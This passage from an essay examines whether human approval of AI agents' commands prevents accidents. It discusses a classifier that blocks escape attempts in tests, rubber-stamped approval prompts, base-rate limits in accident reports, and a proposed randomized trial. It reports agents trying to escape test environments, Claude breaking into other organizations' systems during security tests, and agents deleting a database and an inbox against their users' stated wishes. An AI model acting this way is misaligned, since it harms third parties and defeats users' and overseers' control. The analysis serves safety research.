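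The gate can also be a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for its internal tests that looks for attempts to escape the testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The block doesn't depend on the tested model remembering an instruction. But unlike a database credential without write access, which prevents writes without having to recognize them, the classifier can miss an attempt, as auto mode's classifier sometimes does.

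A check before a command runs may not need a person, and having one may not help. OpenClaw's user wanted approval prompts and would probably have read them. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, even though the software that prompted them worked perfectly.

### Would a person have prevented these accidents?

In a few cases, it is fairly safe to infer that removing the person from the execution step caused the accident. Lemkin and Yue had each said in advance that they didn't want the agent to act, so an agent that could only make suggestions would have left the database and the inbox alone. The inference is much weaker for the 290 reports as a whole.

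The main problem is that nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that a fraction *a* of accidents happen under automatic approval, and that a fraction *s* of all sessions use it. The accident rate under automatic approval, divided by the rate in other sessions, is then

(*a* / (1 − *a*)) ÷ (*s* / (1 − *s*))

In the study, about 80 of 290 accidents, or 28%, happened under automatic approval. Anthropic has said that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started with permissions bypassed. If 25% of sessions across all the agents in the study used automatic approval, the accident rate per session would be 1.1 times the rate with prompts, and automatic approval would make almost no difference. If 10% of sessions used it, its accident rate would be 3.4 times the rate with prompts. At 40%, it would be 0.6 times, and automatic approval would look safer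 than prompts.

This calculation is only an illustration. The Claude Code figure covers one product, in a period after the study's reports ended, and some of the 290 reports describe flaws without an associated user session. But it shows that the same 80 reports are consistent with quite different conclusions. The missing count also rules out comparisons between products. Claude Code's 97 reports and Codex's 61 may reflect how many people use each one and how readily they file complaints.

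An AI company can search its own records for accidents, but the result depends on how it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns cases in which Claude broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

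Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but this is not an agent's accident rate. The search deliberately included all sorts of transcripts, many of which may have involved no internet access. It also targeted serious break-ins, so a false tip to the police might not have counted even if it was in the set.

There is also no comparable collection of accidents from copy-paste execution. People do paste destructive commands, as the victims of the shared chatbot conversations did. But someone who deletes a folder by running a chatbot's command has no harness to complain about, and may be too embarrassed to post about it. Copy-paste accidents may therefore look rarer than they were because the person who ran the command was clearly responsible.

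The person had not always left the execution step. In the reports with uninformative prompts, users could not learn enough from the request to judge the command, and many of them would have pasted the same command themselves. The 2023 plugin demonstration is better evidence that removing the person caused accidents, because stealing an email took several steps that a person would have had to carry out knowingly.

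A proper test would give the same model and the same jobs to people assigned at random to three groups: one that copies commands by hand, one that approves them in a harness, and one that lets the agent run alone. The researchers would have to count the harm in every session, including leaks that no user noticed, and record how much of it people could undo. They would also have to count completed jobs, because a person who copies by hand may cause fewer accidents in an afternoon by finishing fewer jobs.

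The test would have to be large because accidents are rare. If serious harm occurred in one session in 1,000 and one of the arrangements halved it, researchers would need about 47,000 sessions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most universities could not run a test that large. Anthropic or OpenAI could compare approval prompts with automatic approval this way, and would learn what Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions could not show. The copy-paste group would be much harder to recruit, because few people would now agree to do 40 steps by hand when software can do the copying.
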